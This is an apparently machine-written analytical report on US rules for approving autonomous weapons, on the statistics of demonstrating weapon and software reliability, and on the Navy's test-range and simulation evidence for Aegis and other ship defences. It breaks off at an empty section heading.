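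Whether an automated weapon is lawful depends partly on how well its software distinguishes targets, which a lawyer can't judge from a design drawing. The legal review therefore relies on the same test data the engineers use, and a favourable opinion adds little independent evidence of reliability. The review assesses the weapon for its intended use, so a commander who sends a lawful weapon into a crowded market may still break the law.

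### The senior review and its exemptions

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

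The first round mostly concerns design and plans. The officials check, for example, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that there is a plan for realistic testing, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. By the second round, they need test data that cover possible enemy actions, proof that engineers can correct the software quickly enough, adequate training for crews, a completed legal review, and a working system for monitoring changes in the weapon's use and surroundings.

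A modified weapon must go through both rounds again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from those the officials approved. This is a sound rule for weapons moved to a new setting, because approval for use on the open sea doesn't automatically cover use in a city. Its effect depends on how officials interpret "substantially", which the directive doesn't define.

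The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver doesn't cover testing or the legal review.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode meant for autonomous operation. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they target only "materiel" (equipment, not people) and defend crewed ships, vehicles or aircraft, or staffed bases, against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for slower methods. The 2023 text also exempts supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

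Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot therefore need no senior review for their usual defensive work. There is a reasonable case for this exemption, since these weapons work close to what they defend, a crew can stop them, and the alternative may be to lose the ship. But it depends on a weapon's intended use, regardless of its record. The word "materiel" does not appear to exclude crewed aircraft, since an aircraft is equipment even with a pilot inside. Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 while doing the kind of job the exemption covers.

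In 2019 the Pentagon stated that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. The rule was seven years old by then, so either the military was developing very few weapons outside the exemptions, or the exemptions were broad enough to cover nearly everything it wanted. Later evidence doesn't settle which. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a spokesperson who declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon, and its *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as still "largely unforthcoming" in June 2026. Outsiders cannot tell how strictly officials apply the published requirements or whether any weapon has failed.

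Michael Horowitz, the official then responsible for the policy, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive also doesn't cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense. Written rules don't guarantee compliance, either. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a report on the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials acknowledged these projects don't always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. Those guidelines are broader than the directive, so this is only indirect evidence about weapon reviews.

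### The overdue revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, orders an update to the directive within 90 days and requires a review every year. That deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version seems to have appeared, so any changes to the test rules remain unknown.

The memorandum gives conflicting hints about the requirements for approval. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. Its definition of robustness includes performance "outside intended operating conditions". If the Pentagon included this in its weapon tests, the tests would become harder, because testers would have to try situations the designers had not planned for.

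The memorandum also required the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to submit standard test methods for national security AI within 120 days, by 3 October. White House officials review these methods before publication "where appropriate", so some may never become public.

### Speed and friendly fire

The White House argues that earlier administrations slowed AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors went ahead. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has applied similar reasoning to weapons that shoot down drones. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force who contrasts a "slow-moving bureaucracy" with a "fast-moving threat". A corrected version of the guidance followed in November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone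 guidance*, describes its aim as reforming the lengthy process of buying and fielding such weapons.

Delaying approval can also harm people. Suppose five attack drones a month reach a base, and a new gun would stop four of them. If approval takes six months longer than necessary, the base takes 24 hits that the gun would have prevented. An approval process can make the same two kinds of error as the weapon itself, by letting a bad weapon through or holding a good one back.

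However, this argument is strongest for weapons that are already exempt from the senior review. A supervised gun that defends a staffed base against drones is exempt, so any delay comes from purchasing rules, testing or a shortage of test ranges. Loosening the senior review would mainly speed up other weapons, such as drones that search for targets by themselves, and the deputy secretary can already waive the review for those in urgent cases.

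Weapons can be approved faster without being tested less. In a December 2025 report, the GAO made 13 recommendations for updating the Pentagon's test policies so that troops could get weapons sooner, according to the Military.com article *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025).

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, fears that the revision will weaken the safeguards. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and asked how the new directive would prevent them. He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into attacking American or allied forces, or local civilians, in the hope that the host country would restrict or revoke American access to its bases and airspace. On this view, testing against ordinary jamming and decoys isn't enough, because the enemy may be trying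 to make the weapon fire at the wrong target rather than to avoid being hit.

Gallego wrote a week after the memorandum, before anyone outside the government could have seen a draft, so the letter isn't evidence that the Pentagon plans to cut testing. Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, is less worried, and said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. Commanders have strong reasons to avoid weapons that might kill their own troops, but they can only act on faults they know about. A shortened test is especially likely to miss mistakes that occur only with an unusual combination of aircraft, codes and timing.

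The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but not a human operator in the loop, so it can allow a weapon that fires without an operator's approval. This weakens a defence official's assurance to NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

### What Congress has done

Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to provide information. The defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires it to notify congressional committees of changes to the directive within 30 days, and the following year's act requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for fiscal year 2026 contains nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The institute lists a steering committee on advanced AI and a standard framework for assessing the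 AI models the Pentagon uses among the most notable. Neither puts the directive's weapon tests into law.

Bills for fiscal year 2027 would go further. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, MeriTalk reported. That version would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive would then cover software that proposes targets but doesn't fire anything.

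The Senate committee's version of the bill would write the existing review process into law and add criteria for testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would have to allow supervision and manual control, and keep records of their target selection data and logic. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These two rules on records may be the most useful part of the bill for judging reliability, because target selection logs could show some of the correct decisions to hold fire that are missing from combat records.

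The same bill makes the director of operational test and evaluation responsible for ensuring that weapons work against enemies that adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The proposed cut is a stronger reason for concern about testing than the memorandum's wording, because independent testers with a third of the money would probably have to examine fewer weapons or examine them less thoroughly.

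The two chambers still had separate versions in mid-July, when *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compared them. Before any of this binds the Pentagon, both chambers must pass a common text and the president must sign it. Until then, the department can rewrite its own test and review rules.

### The British approach

Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, covers military AI in general, whether or not it selects targets. It applies to a program that orders spare parts as well as to a drone that recognises tanks. Teams must assess the risks throughout a system's life, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. Phalanx follows fixed rules about speed and course, so it probably falls outside JSP 936 and under ordinary weapon safety rules. The American directive covers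 Phalanx but exempts it from the senior review.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges Britain to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol and reviews the legality of weapons under its own policy.

British safety rules rely heavily on the safety case, a reasoned argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. One advantage is that when a weapon moves to a new setting, someone has to explain why the old evidence still applies. But the quality of a safety case depends on how sceptical its writers are. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official report, found that the aircraft's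 safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was safe anyway. Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot have service records of similar length, so people could make the same assumption about them.

No common international standard exists for approving such weapons. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva gave experts two years to draft rules for autonomous weapons, but left open whether the rules would be legally binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026).

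## How much testing a reliability claim needs

Suppose the Pentagon defined the "sufficient confidence" its directive requires as 95 per cent confidence that a weapon decides wrongly in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. The weapon would then have to complete 299 trials without a mistake.

### Trials without a failure

If a weapon fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, it gets through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. A weapon that fails one time in ten survives ten trials 35 per cent of the time, so ten clean trials are poor evidence. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence continue until a weapon that bad would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean record. That means (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, or

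n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

For small p the formula is close to n = 3/p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons of the same rule in reverse: after n operations without a certain complication, its risk could still be as high as 3/n. By that rule, a drone that has flown a thousand missions without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 0.3 per cent.

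The 95 per cent confidence level means that a weapon with a true failure rate of 1 per cent would pass the 299-trial test by luck about 5 times in 100. It is not the probability that a weapon that passed is reliable, which also depends on how many unreliable weapons manufacturers submit.

Such tests also often reject good weapons. A weapon that fails 0.5 per cent of the time, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Tests of equipment reliability have the same problem. DOT&E's *FY 2012 Annual Report* (2012), from the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, gives the example of a system that must complete a six-hour mission 99 per cent of the time. It needs a mean of about 600 hours between failures, and checking that takes at least 1,800 hours of testing. If the requirement is 95 per cent, 360 hours of testing is enough.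 Both test times are three times the required mean. This common rule of thumb gives 80 per cent confidence if testers allow one failure. The STAT T&E COE (2013), a Pentagon-funded centre for test statistics, objects that the rule rejects acceptable systems. A radar twice as reliable as required would fail such a test 44 per cent of the time.

A small stock of weapons requires fewer tests, but only for some faults. Darby (2010), in *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability*, calculated how many nuclear weapons the United States has to test. Having 90 per cent confidence in 95 per cent reliability requires 45 tests without a failure if the stock is very large, but 37 if the stock is 100, because the tests then cover a good share of it. This reduction applies to defects in individual weapons, such as a bad weld. A mistake in targeting software is present in every copy, so testing every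 copy once under the same conditions would reveal no more than testing one.

Independent trials are hard to achieve because software given the same input usually produces the same output. Flying one target along one course 299 times is therefore closer to one trial than to 299. The trials have to vary as real encounters do.

DOT&E recommends measuring quantities instead of counting passes and failures where possible. Testers need about a third as many trials to establish a missile's median miss distance as to establish its probability of a hit. Something similar might work for decisions to fire, if testers recorded the threat score the software gave each harmless track. Scores far below the firing threshold would be better evidence of reliability than scores just below it. But to estimate how often very rare mistakes happen this way, testers have to assume that the scores of unusual tracks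 follow the same curve as those of ordinary ones.

### Two wrong shots in eleven

Combat rarely provides hundreds of trials. According to *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and two of them (18 per cent) were against friendly aircraft. The 95 per cent interval for the underlying rate is roughly 2 to 52 per cent. If the rate were at the lower end, the chance of two or more such engagements in 11 would have been 1 in 40, the same as the chance of two or fewer if it were at the upper end. Even with ten times as many engagements and the same share against friendly aircraft (20 in 110), the interval would be about 11 to 27 per cent.

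These intervals treat the engagements as independent, which is doubtful because the batteries used similar software in one short campaign. The rate is also a share of shots, not of the friendly aircraft that came near a battery.

A small sample can provide stronger evidence that a weapon is unreliable than that it is reliable. If only one Patriot engagement in 1,000 were wrong, the chance of two or more wrong engagements in 11 would be about 1 in 18,000. But even if all 11 had been correct, the failure rate could still have been 24 per cent.

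### Averages over conditions

A weapon's overall failure rate is a weighted sum of its failure rates in different conditions:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ,

where each w is the share of encounters that take place in that condition. Take a weapon that fails 1 per cent of the time in clear conditions and 20 per cent in clutter. If 90 per cent of its encounters are in the clear, it fails 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 per cent of the time. If the proportions are reversed, as they might be off a crowded coast, the same weapon fails 18.1 per cent of the time.

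DOT&E complained that some test agencies planned trials to cover many conditions and then reported a single average. Reporting each condition separately is more honest and shows how thin the evidence can be. Suppose testers run 300 trials without a failure, 270 in the clear and 30 in clutter. They can rule out failure rates above 1.1 per cent in the clear, but only those above 9.5 per cent in clutter. Combining these limits gives an upper limit of 8.7 per cent on the overall failure rate off the crowded coast. That is somewhat too pessimistic, since both rates are unlikely to be at their limits at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because this pessimism compounds when analysts combine such limits.

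Five conditions that can each be present or absent, such as jamming or a nearby coast, make 32 combinations. Testing each combination to the 1 per cent standard would take 9,568 trials without a failure. Testers can avoid most of these trials by using a method called design of experiments, in which they test a subset of the combinations and estimate the effect of each condition from all the trials at once. This method relies on the conditions acting mostly separately or in pairs. If a weapon fails only when jamming, a coastline and a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder coincide, the subset may not include that case.

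### When hostile tracks are rare

Even an accurate identifier can be wrong most of the times it calls a track hostile. Suppose it catches 99 per cent of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of all others. Among 100,000 tracks, of which one in 1,000 is hostile, it flags 99 of the 100 hostile tracks and 999 of the 99,900 others. Only 99 of its 1,098 hostile calls are right, which is 9 per cent. If half the tracks are hostile, 99 per cent of its hostile calls are right. In general, with a share h of hostile tracks, a detection rate d and a false-flag rate f, the share of correct hostile calls is

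hd / (hd + (1 − h)f).

Ignoring h is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, found that the false-alarm rate limits the performance of software that looks for hackers, because real attacks are rare among huge numbers of harmless events. The same is true of the identifier above. Raising its detection rate to 100 per cent would barely help. For 90 per cent of its hostile calls to be right, it could flag no more than about one harmless track in 9,000. By the zero-failure formula, demonstrating that rate would take about 27,000 harmless tracks without a false flag.

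The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, applied this reasoning to air defence in *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (1993). When the United States controls the air, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably friendly, so a missing IFF reply is unlikely to justify firing. Commanders can also change the base rate. They traditionally gave missile batteries strips of airspace that friendly aircraft had to avoid, so that crews could treat anything inside as hostile. But pilots can stray into these areas, and in the 1991 Gulf War friendly aircraft repeatedly entered the Army's air defence areas. No ground-based defences shot any down, because Patriot batteries had standing orders not to fire at aircraft. The absence of such losses is evidence that the orders worked, but it doesn't show how well Patriot could identify aircraft.

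### Software that must almost never fail

Two papers from 1993 explain that testing can show very little about extremely rare software failures. The standard example is the requirement that critical systems in airliners fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure.

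Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the test time for a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, which implies a mean of 10 billion hours between failures. A single copy on test would take over a million years, on average, to fail once. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

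Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, started instead from a program that has already run for T hours without failing. For an observer with no other knowledge, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is T / (T + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50 per cent chance of running for another 1,000, but only a 10 per cent chance of running for another 9,000. Engineers can often justify more confidence in a mechanical part by testing it under more stress than it will meet in use. A beam that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 30. Software has no such continuity, and may handle a difficult case correctly but fail on an easy one.

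Weapons seldom have to meet a one-in-a-billion standard. Littlewood and Strigini note that armed forces often accept lower safety requirements than civilian users, because the advanced technology that protects them from an enemy also brings more faults. But even a modest goal can be hard to demonstrate for a whole fleet. Suppose a navy wants its whole fleet to average less than one wrong shot a year. To show this with 95 per cent confidence from experience alone, the fleet has to operate for three years without a wrong shot, however many ships it has.

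### Evidence other than test hours

Testers usually know something about a weapon before the first trial. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should use this knowledge openly, since it is "better to be candid than conservative". In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, earlier experience counts as extra hours without failure. If new software has run for 1,000 hours without failure and its predecessor ran for 20,000, the new software has an even chance of running another 21,000 hours without failure if the old record counts in full, and another 1,000 if it doesn't count. But there is no accepted measure of how similar two programs are. A developer's good record also helps less than one might expect. After ten successful projects out of ten, an observer with no other information should put the chance of another success at 11 in 12.

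Using earlier evidence this way assumes that the new weapon and its surroundings resemble the old ones. That is reasonable for a small update to a ship's gun, but it would be a poor assumption for Patriot's automatic mode if, as Hawley was told, the mode came from Safeguard.

Formal proof avoids sampling. Engineers describe the program and its requirements in mathematical terms and prove that the program meets the requirements for every possible input. For example, a proof might show that software never sends a launch command while the safety key is off. The value of a proof depends on whether it is correct and whether the description matches the real world. A proof that a drone never fires when its navigation system places it outside its assigned area doesn't prevent it from firing there if jamming makes the navigation wrong. Engineers also can't prove that a track is a hostile aircraft,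 because "hostile aircraft" has no mathematical definition.

Proof is most useful when combined with testing. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, suggest treating it as evidence for a "probability of perfection", the chance that the software has no faults at all. If engineers are 99 per cent sure that it has none, and testing shows that any remaining faults would cause failure at most once in 1,000 uses, the overall risk is at most 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. The weak point is the engineers' 99 per cent confidence. The tools for proof had improved since 1993, but Littlewood and Strigini found that people still weren't recording how often a supposedly proved property turned out to be false.

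Simulation can run huge numbers of trials, and it suits weapons better than aircraft controls. Butler and Finelli's impossibly long test times apply to a program that handles ten inputs a second. By their formula, if a system receives one input a day and a computer can test each in a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing would meet the same standard. A weapon may make only a few firing decisions a day, although its tracking software runs continuously. Butler and Finelli warn that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that someone also has to determine whether each output was correct.

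Cheap computing has since made very long simulated tests practical, as Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011. The main doubt now is whether the simulation and the method of scoring its results are right. If one real encounter in 1,000 involves a situation that the simulation leaves out, and the weapon always fails in that situation, its true failure rate is at least 0.1 per cent, but even a billion simulated runs without a failure would not reveal this.

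To use a reliability growth model, engineers fix each fault as it appears, record how long the program runs before the next one, and extrapolate the trend. Littlewood and Strigini show that further testing brings diminishing returns, using data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. This happens because the frequent faults appear first, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

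Butler and Finelli applied a reliability growth model to six experimental programs. Even if reliability kept improving exactly on trend, it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find all the faults that had to be fixed before a program met the airliner standard. Such models also generally assume that fixes work, but a bad fix can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. The models are useful for modest reliability goals if the test inputs resemble those in real use.

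Engineers have also tried having several teams write the same program separately, with the versions voting on each output. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when researchers ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would allow. Some inputs are hard, and different programmers make similar mistakes on them. People make the same assumption of independence about supervised weapons when they multiply the software's error rate by the crew's.

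The reliability that testers can establish depends on the system and the evidence available about it, so none of this implies a universal limit. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that people cited them for such a limit, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, which they had never proposed. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, a paper from a British defence laboratory, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all.

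When developers cannot test software enough to support a reliability claim, they can add safeguards around it so that it does not need to be so reliable. British nuclear regulators in the early 1990s told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, which pushed designers towards separate backup systems. For weapons, a locked launcher or a zone closed to friendly aircraft similarly reduces reliance on the software.

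### Combinations nobody tested

Tests can miss failures even when the sample is large. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however careful people are. The parts of these systems interact in ways that designers did not foresee. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to intervene. A small fault in one part can then combine with a harmless condition in another and cause a disaster.

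As a weapon gains components, the number of combinations of their states soon becomes too large to test. Thirty components with two possible states each have 1,740 possible pairs of states, which testers could cover, but more than a billion combinations of all thirty. The weapon's surroundings add many more. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) cites a false alarm in 1979, when American missile-warning computers reported a major Soviet attack. By this account, someone loaded data from a training tape just as a circuit briefly failed at a ground station. Testing either event alone would not have produced the alarm.

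In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) applies the theory to weapons that choose their own targets. He argues that more testing makes accidents less likely but cannot rule them out, and that the damage depends on how long a weapon misbehaves before someone can stop it. A weapon that waits for approval before each shot may make one mistake, while an autonomous weapon could repeat the mistake until it runs out of ammunition, and others with the same software could do so at the same time.

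The argument about untested combinations is sound, but it doesn't show how often accidents will happen. Accidents could be inevitable at a rate of one a month or one a century, and a navy deciding whether to switch on an automatic mode needs to know which to expect. Coupling also varies with how crews use a weapon. An Aegis ship is less tightly coupled when its crew must approve every launch than when the system launches missiles automatically under set rules.

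Researchers who study high-reliability organisations reply that good organisations can prevent such accidents. Their main military examples are the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and submarines, which have excellent safety records despite complex and dangerous technology. The researchers credit habits such as deferring to whoever knows most, regardless of rank, and studying small failures before they become large ones. Authority is centralised in routine work but can pass to people on the spot in an emergency.

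Their reply assumes that an organisation gets enough practice and feedback to learn. An aircraft carrier's crew launches and lands aircraft constantly and sees at once when something goes wrong, but an air defence crew may serve for years without firing at a real target. If its software misidentifies a distant airliner and nobody fires, the mistake may go unnoticed. The safety records are also weaker evidence than they look, because researchers picked these organisations partly for their good records. Still, the organisations' habits can help with the failures that testing misses, if crews report odd tracks and near misses and engineers investigate them.

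Ding criticises both schools for concentrating on what happens after a weapon enters service. One study of military aviation accidents found that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related decisions were made in the early concept stage. If crews first use the software in the final tests, they may not discover a dangerous combination until the design is too expensive to change.

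## Evidence from test ranges and simulation

The US Navy tests ship defences by flying target drones that imitate anti-ship missiles. The ship has to find each drone, track it and shoot it down with the radar, software and interceptors it would use in war. These tests can expose faults that appear only when all these parts are used together. But drones and interceptors are expensive, and a drone on course to hit a ship could kill people on board.

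Safety rules therefore keep the drones away from crewed ships. In 2014 DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, put the minimum distance at about 1.5 nautical miles (2.8 kilometres) for subsonic drones and 5 nautical miles (9.3 kilometres) for supersonic ones. The Navy had tightened its rules after a drone struck the cruiser USS Chancellorsville in November 2013. GAO's *Arleigh Burke Destroyers*, a 2016 report by the congressional auditor, describes slightly looser limits. Supersonic drones had to fly a course that passed at least 2.75 nautical miles (5.1 kilometres) to one side of the ship, and they could not swerve as some real missiles do.

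A drone that stays at least 5.1 kilometres away never comes within range of Phalanx, which opens fire at 1.8 or 3.6 kilometres, depending on the source. Its approach also presents a different problem for software that judges threats by the closing speed measured on radar. A missile flying straight at a ship at 700 metres per second closes at that speed. A drone flying at the same speed on a line 5.1 kilometres to one side is closing at only 370 metres per second when it is 6 kilometres away, and soon afterwards it starts to recede.

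To test defences against the last few kilometres of an attack, the US Navy uses an uncrewed ship, the former USS Paul F. Foster. Operators have steered this nearly 50-year-old destroyer by remote control as a "self-defense test ship" since 2006. Drones can manoeuvre realistically and pass within 400 feet (about 120 metres) of it. Engineers fit it with the combat system of whichever ship they want to test. In one trial off California, described by Naval Technology, the system for the aircraft carrier USS Gerald R. Ford located, classified, tracked and engaged two drones in a staged raid. Because no sailors are on board, these trials are better evidence of how the equipment performs than of how a crew would perform under attack.

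### Probability of raid annihilation

One missile that gets through can sink a ship, so the Navy states its self-defence requirements as a probability of raid annihilation. This is the chance that a ship defeats every missile in a particular raid, by shooting it down or diverting it with jamming. DOT&E's public reports on Aegis don't give the probability the Navy requires.

If a ship stops each missile with probability q, and the outcomes are independent, it stops all k missiles in a raid with probability q^k. A ship that stops 95 per cent of single missiles would stop every missile in 81 per cent of four-missile raids and 66 per cent of eight-missile raids.

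In practice the outcomes aren't independent, because all the missiles in a raid face the same radar, software and crew. Suppose the radar fails in 5 per cent of raids, letting every missile through, and the ship stops every missile in the others. It still stops 95 per cent of missiles on average, but it now defeats 95 per cent of raids of any size. A stream of missiles from one direction can have the opposite effect, since the ship may still be busy with the first when the second arrives. Testers therefore can't predict the result of a raid from shots at single drones.

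Testers also can't stage enough raids to measure reliability well. Ruling out a failure rate of one in ten with 95% confidence takes 29 raids without a failure, for one type of missile in one set of conditions. In fiscal year 2021, the US Navy carried out three missile events on the test ship for its Zumwalt destroyers, according to Inside Defense.

The Navy simulates most of the raids it uses to test ship defences. DOT&E's *Air Warfare (AW) Ship Self-Defense Enterprise*, a report on fiscal year 2022, describes three phases. The Navy first shoots at drones attacking the test ship, then at drones flying near a crewed ship of the new class. Finally, it runs computer models of enemy missiles against a simulation of the combat system. The live shots show that the defences work in a few cases and provide data for checking the simulation. The Navy then uses the simulation to estimate the probability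 that the defences would work in many other cases.

Raid annihilation measures only missed engagements. A ship that fired at every approaching object, including airliners, could achieve a perfect score.

### Checking the simulation against live shots

Before testers can rely on a simulation, it needs accreditation, an official decision that it is good enough for a specific purpose. The main evidence comes from comparing the simulation with live shots. Engineers enter the drone's actual course and the conditions on the day, run the simulation many times, and check whether the real outcome falls within the spread of simulated ones.

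A few successful tests are a weak check on a simulation that predicts a 90 per cent success rate, because a ship that defeats only 70 per cent of raids would still defeat four in a row about a quarter of the time. As in other tests, measurements are more informative than counts of successes. Suppose the simulated radar first detects a drone at 24 kilometres, give or take 1 kilometre, but in three tests the real radar first detects it at 19, 20 and 19 kilometres. The simulation is wrong about the radar, even if the ship shot down all three drones.

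The simulation also has to represent the software actually on the ship. In 2014 the Navy was using MEDUSA, an Aegis simulation from Lockheed Martin, which makes Aegis. MEDUSA modelled the specification, which sets out how the system is supposed to work. DOT&E objected that such a model leaves out coding errors and so overestimates the system's performance. It cited 2011 tests in which live firings and tracking exercises uncovered five software errors in Aegis. Three contributed to one failed engagement with a Standard Missile, the ship's longer-range interceptor. Another contributed to a failed engagement with the shorter-range Evolved Sea Sparrow, and the fifth to several failed simulated engagements.

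A simulation can run the ship's real software, as the Navy's did for its San Antonio class of amphibious ships, so that it has the same coding mistakes as the ship. Its results still depend on models of the radar, the sea and the enemy's missiles.

Accrediting a simulation doesn't settle how far testers can trust its results. In May 2025 the Navy completed its simulated raids for the Zumwalt class, which covered more scenarios than the live shots. The programme office had recommended accrediting the simulation after a review in December 2024, but DOT&E was still working with the Navy's testers on how to use it appropriately.

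### What the test office found on Aegis

DOT&E judges effectiveness and suitability separately. Effectiveness is whether a system does its job against a realistic enemy, which includes making the right decisions. Suitability covers, among other things, how often the system breaks down and how often it is ready for use. Most public findings on Aegis concern suitability, so they are evidence about equipment reliability.

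Every report from fiscal year 2023 to 2025 describes unreliable hardware and unstable software in the Aegis Display System, which the crew uses to follow the battle, and in the SPY-1 radar. According to DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* for 2023, radar problems kept the Navy from completing a test on the destroyer USS Preble in August 2023. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* for 2024 describes a missile defence test in March 2024 on the USS Jack H. Lucas, the first destroyer with Baseline 10, a new version of Aegis. Problems with the ship's newer radar and with Aegis itself prevented testers from collecting much of the data they wanted.

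The most serious public finding is in DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* for 2025, published in March 2026. It describes the software version CP 22-1 as "not currently operationally suitable" because of low reliability and availability. This is hard to reconcile with the Navy training text that calls Aegis the most reliable system in the fleet, although that text may describe older versions. DOT&E published no failure rates or repair times, and the details are in a classified report from March 2025.

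Poor availability reduces a ship's chance of surviving a raid. As a hypothetical example, suppose the system runs for an average of 100 hours before failing and takes 5 hours to repair. It is then ready 95 per cent of the time. If the ship defeats 90 per cent of raids when the system is working and none when it isn't, it would defeat 86 per cent overall.

Much less is public about effectiveness. DOT&E's verdict on CP 22-1 is classified, and the office said it had too little data to judge either Baseline 10 or ACB 16, the wider upgrade that includes CP 22-1. A March 2025 test on the cruiser USS Chosin revealed performance problems in both Aegis and the network that ships use to share tracks, but mechanical trouble on the ship cut the test short. None of the three reports records how often Aegis or its crews mistook a harmless aircraft for a threat.

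DOT&E's 2023 report says that limits in the Navy's Combat System Test Bed simulation, as set up for ACB 16, "preclude an end-to-end assessment of self-defense capability". The Navy was also testing ACB 16 without an approved master plan, the document that sets out which tests are necessary and who pays for them. DOT&E approved one in September 2024, but the plan already needed an update to cover a newer version.

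The expected completion dates have slipped as well:

| DOT&E report for fiscal year | Versions planned in ACB 16 | End of ACB 16 tests | End of Baseline 10 tests | Test bed accredited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | Late 2024 | 2027 or later | 2027 |
| 2024 | 5 | 2025 | 2028 | 2028 |
| 2025 | 6 | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 |

Except for "late 2024", the dates are American fiscal years, which end in September. Broken equipment caused some of the delay, but the Navy also kept adding versions to test. Each new version may correct faults in the last one, but it also makes earlier results less relevant, so the Navy may never have a complete set of tests for the software its ships are using.

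Other ships had larger gaps in testing. DOT&E reported that, by the end of fiscal year 2022, both types of littoral combat ship, a small warship for coastal waters, had deployed without any operational test of their defences against anti-ship missiles. It also warned that the Navy might not have enough spare older-model Evolved Sea Sparrow missiles to test two new ships, because that model was no longer in production.

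### Whether Aegis needed its own test ship

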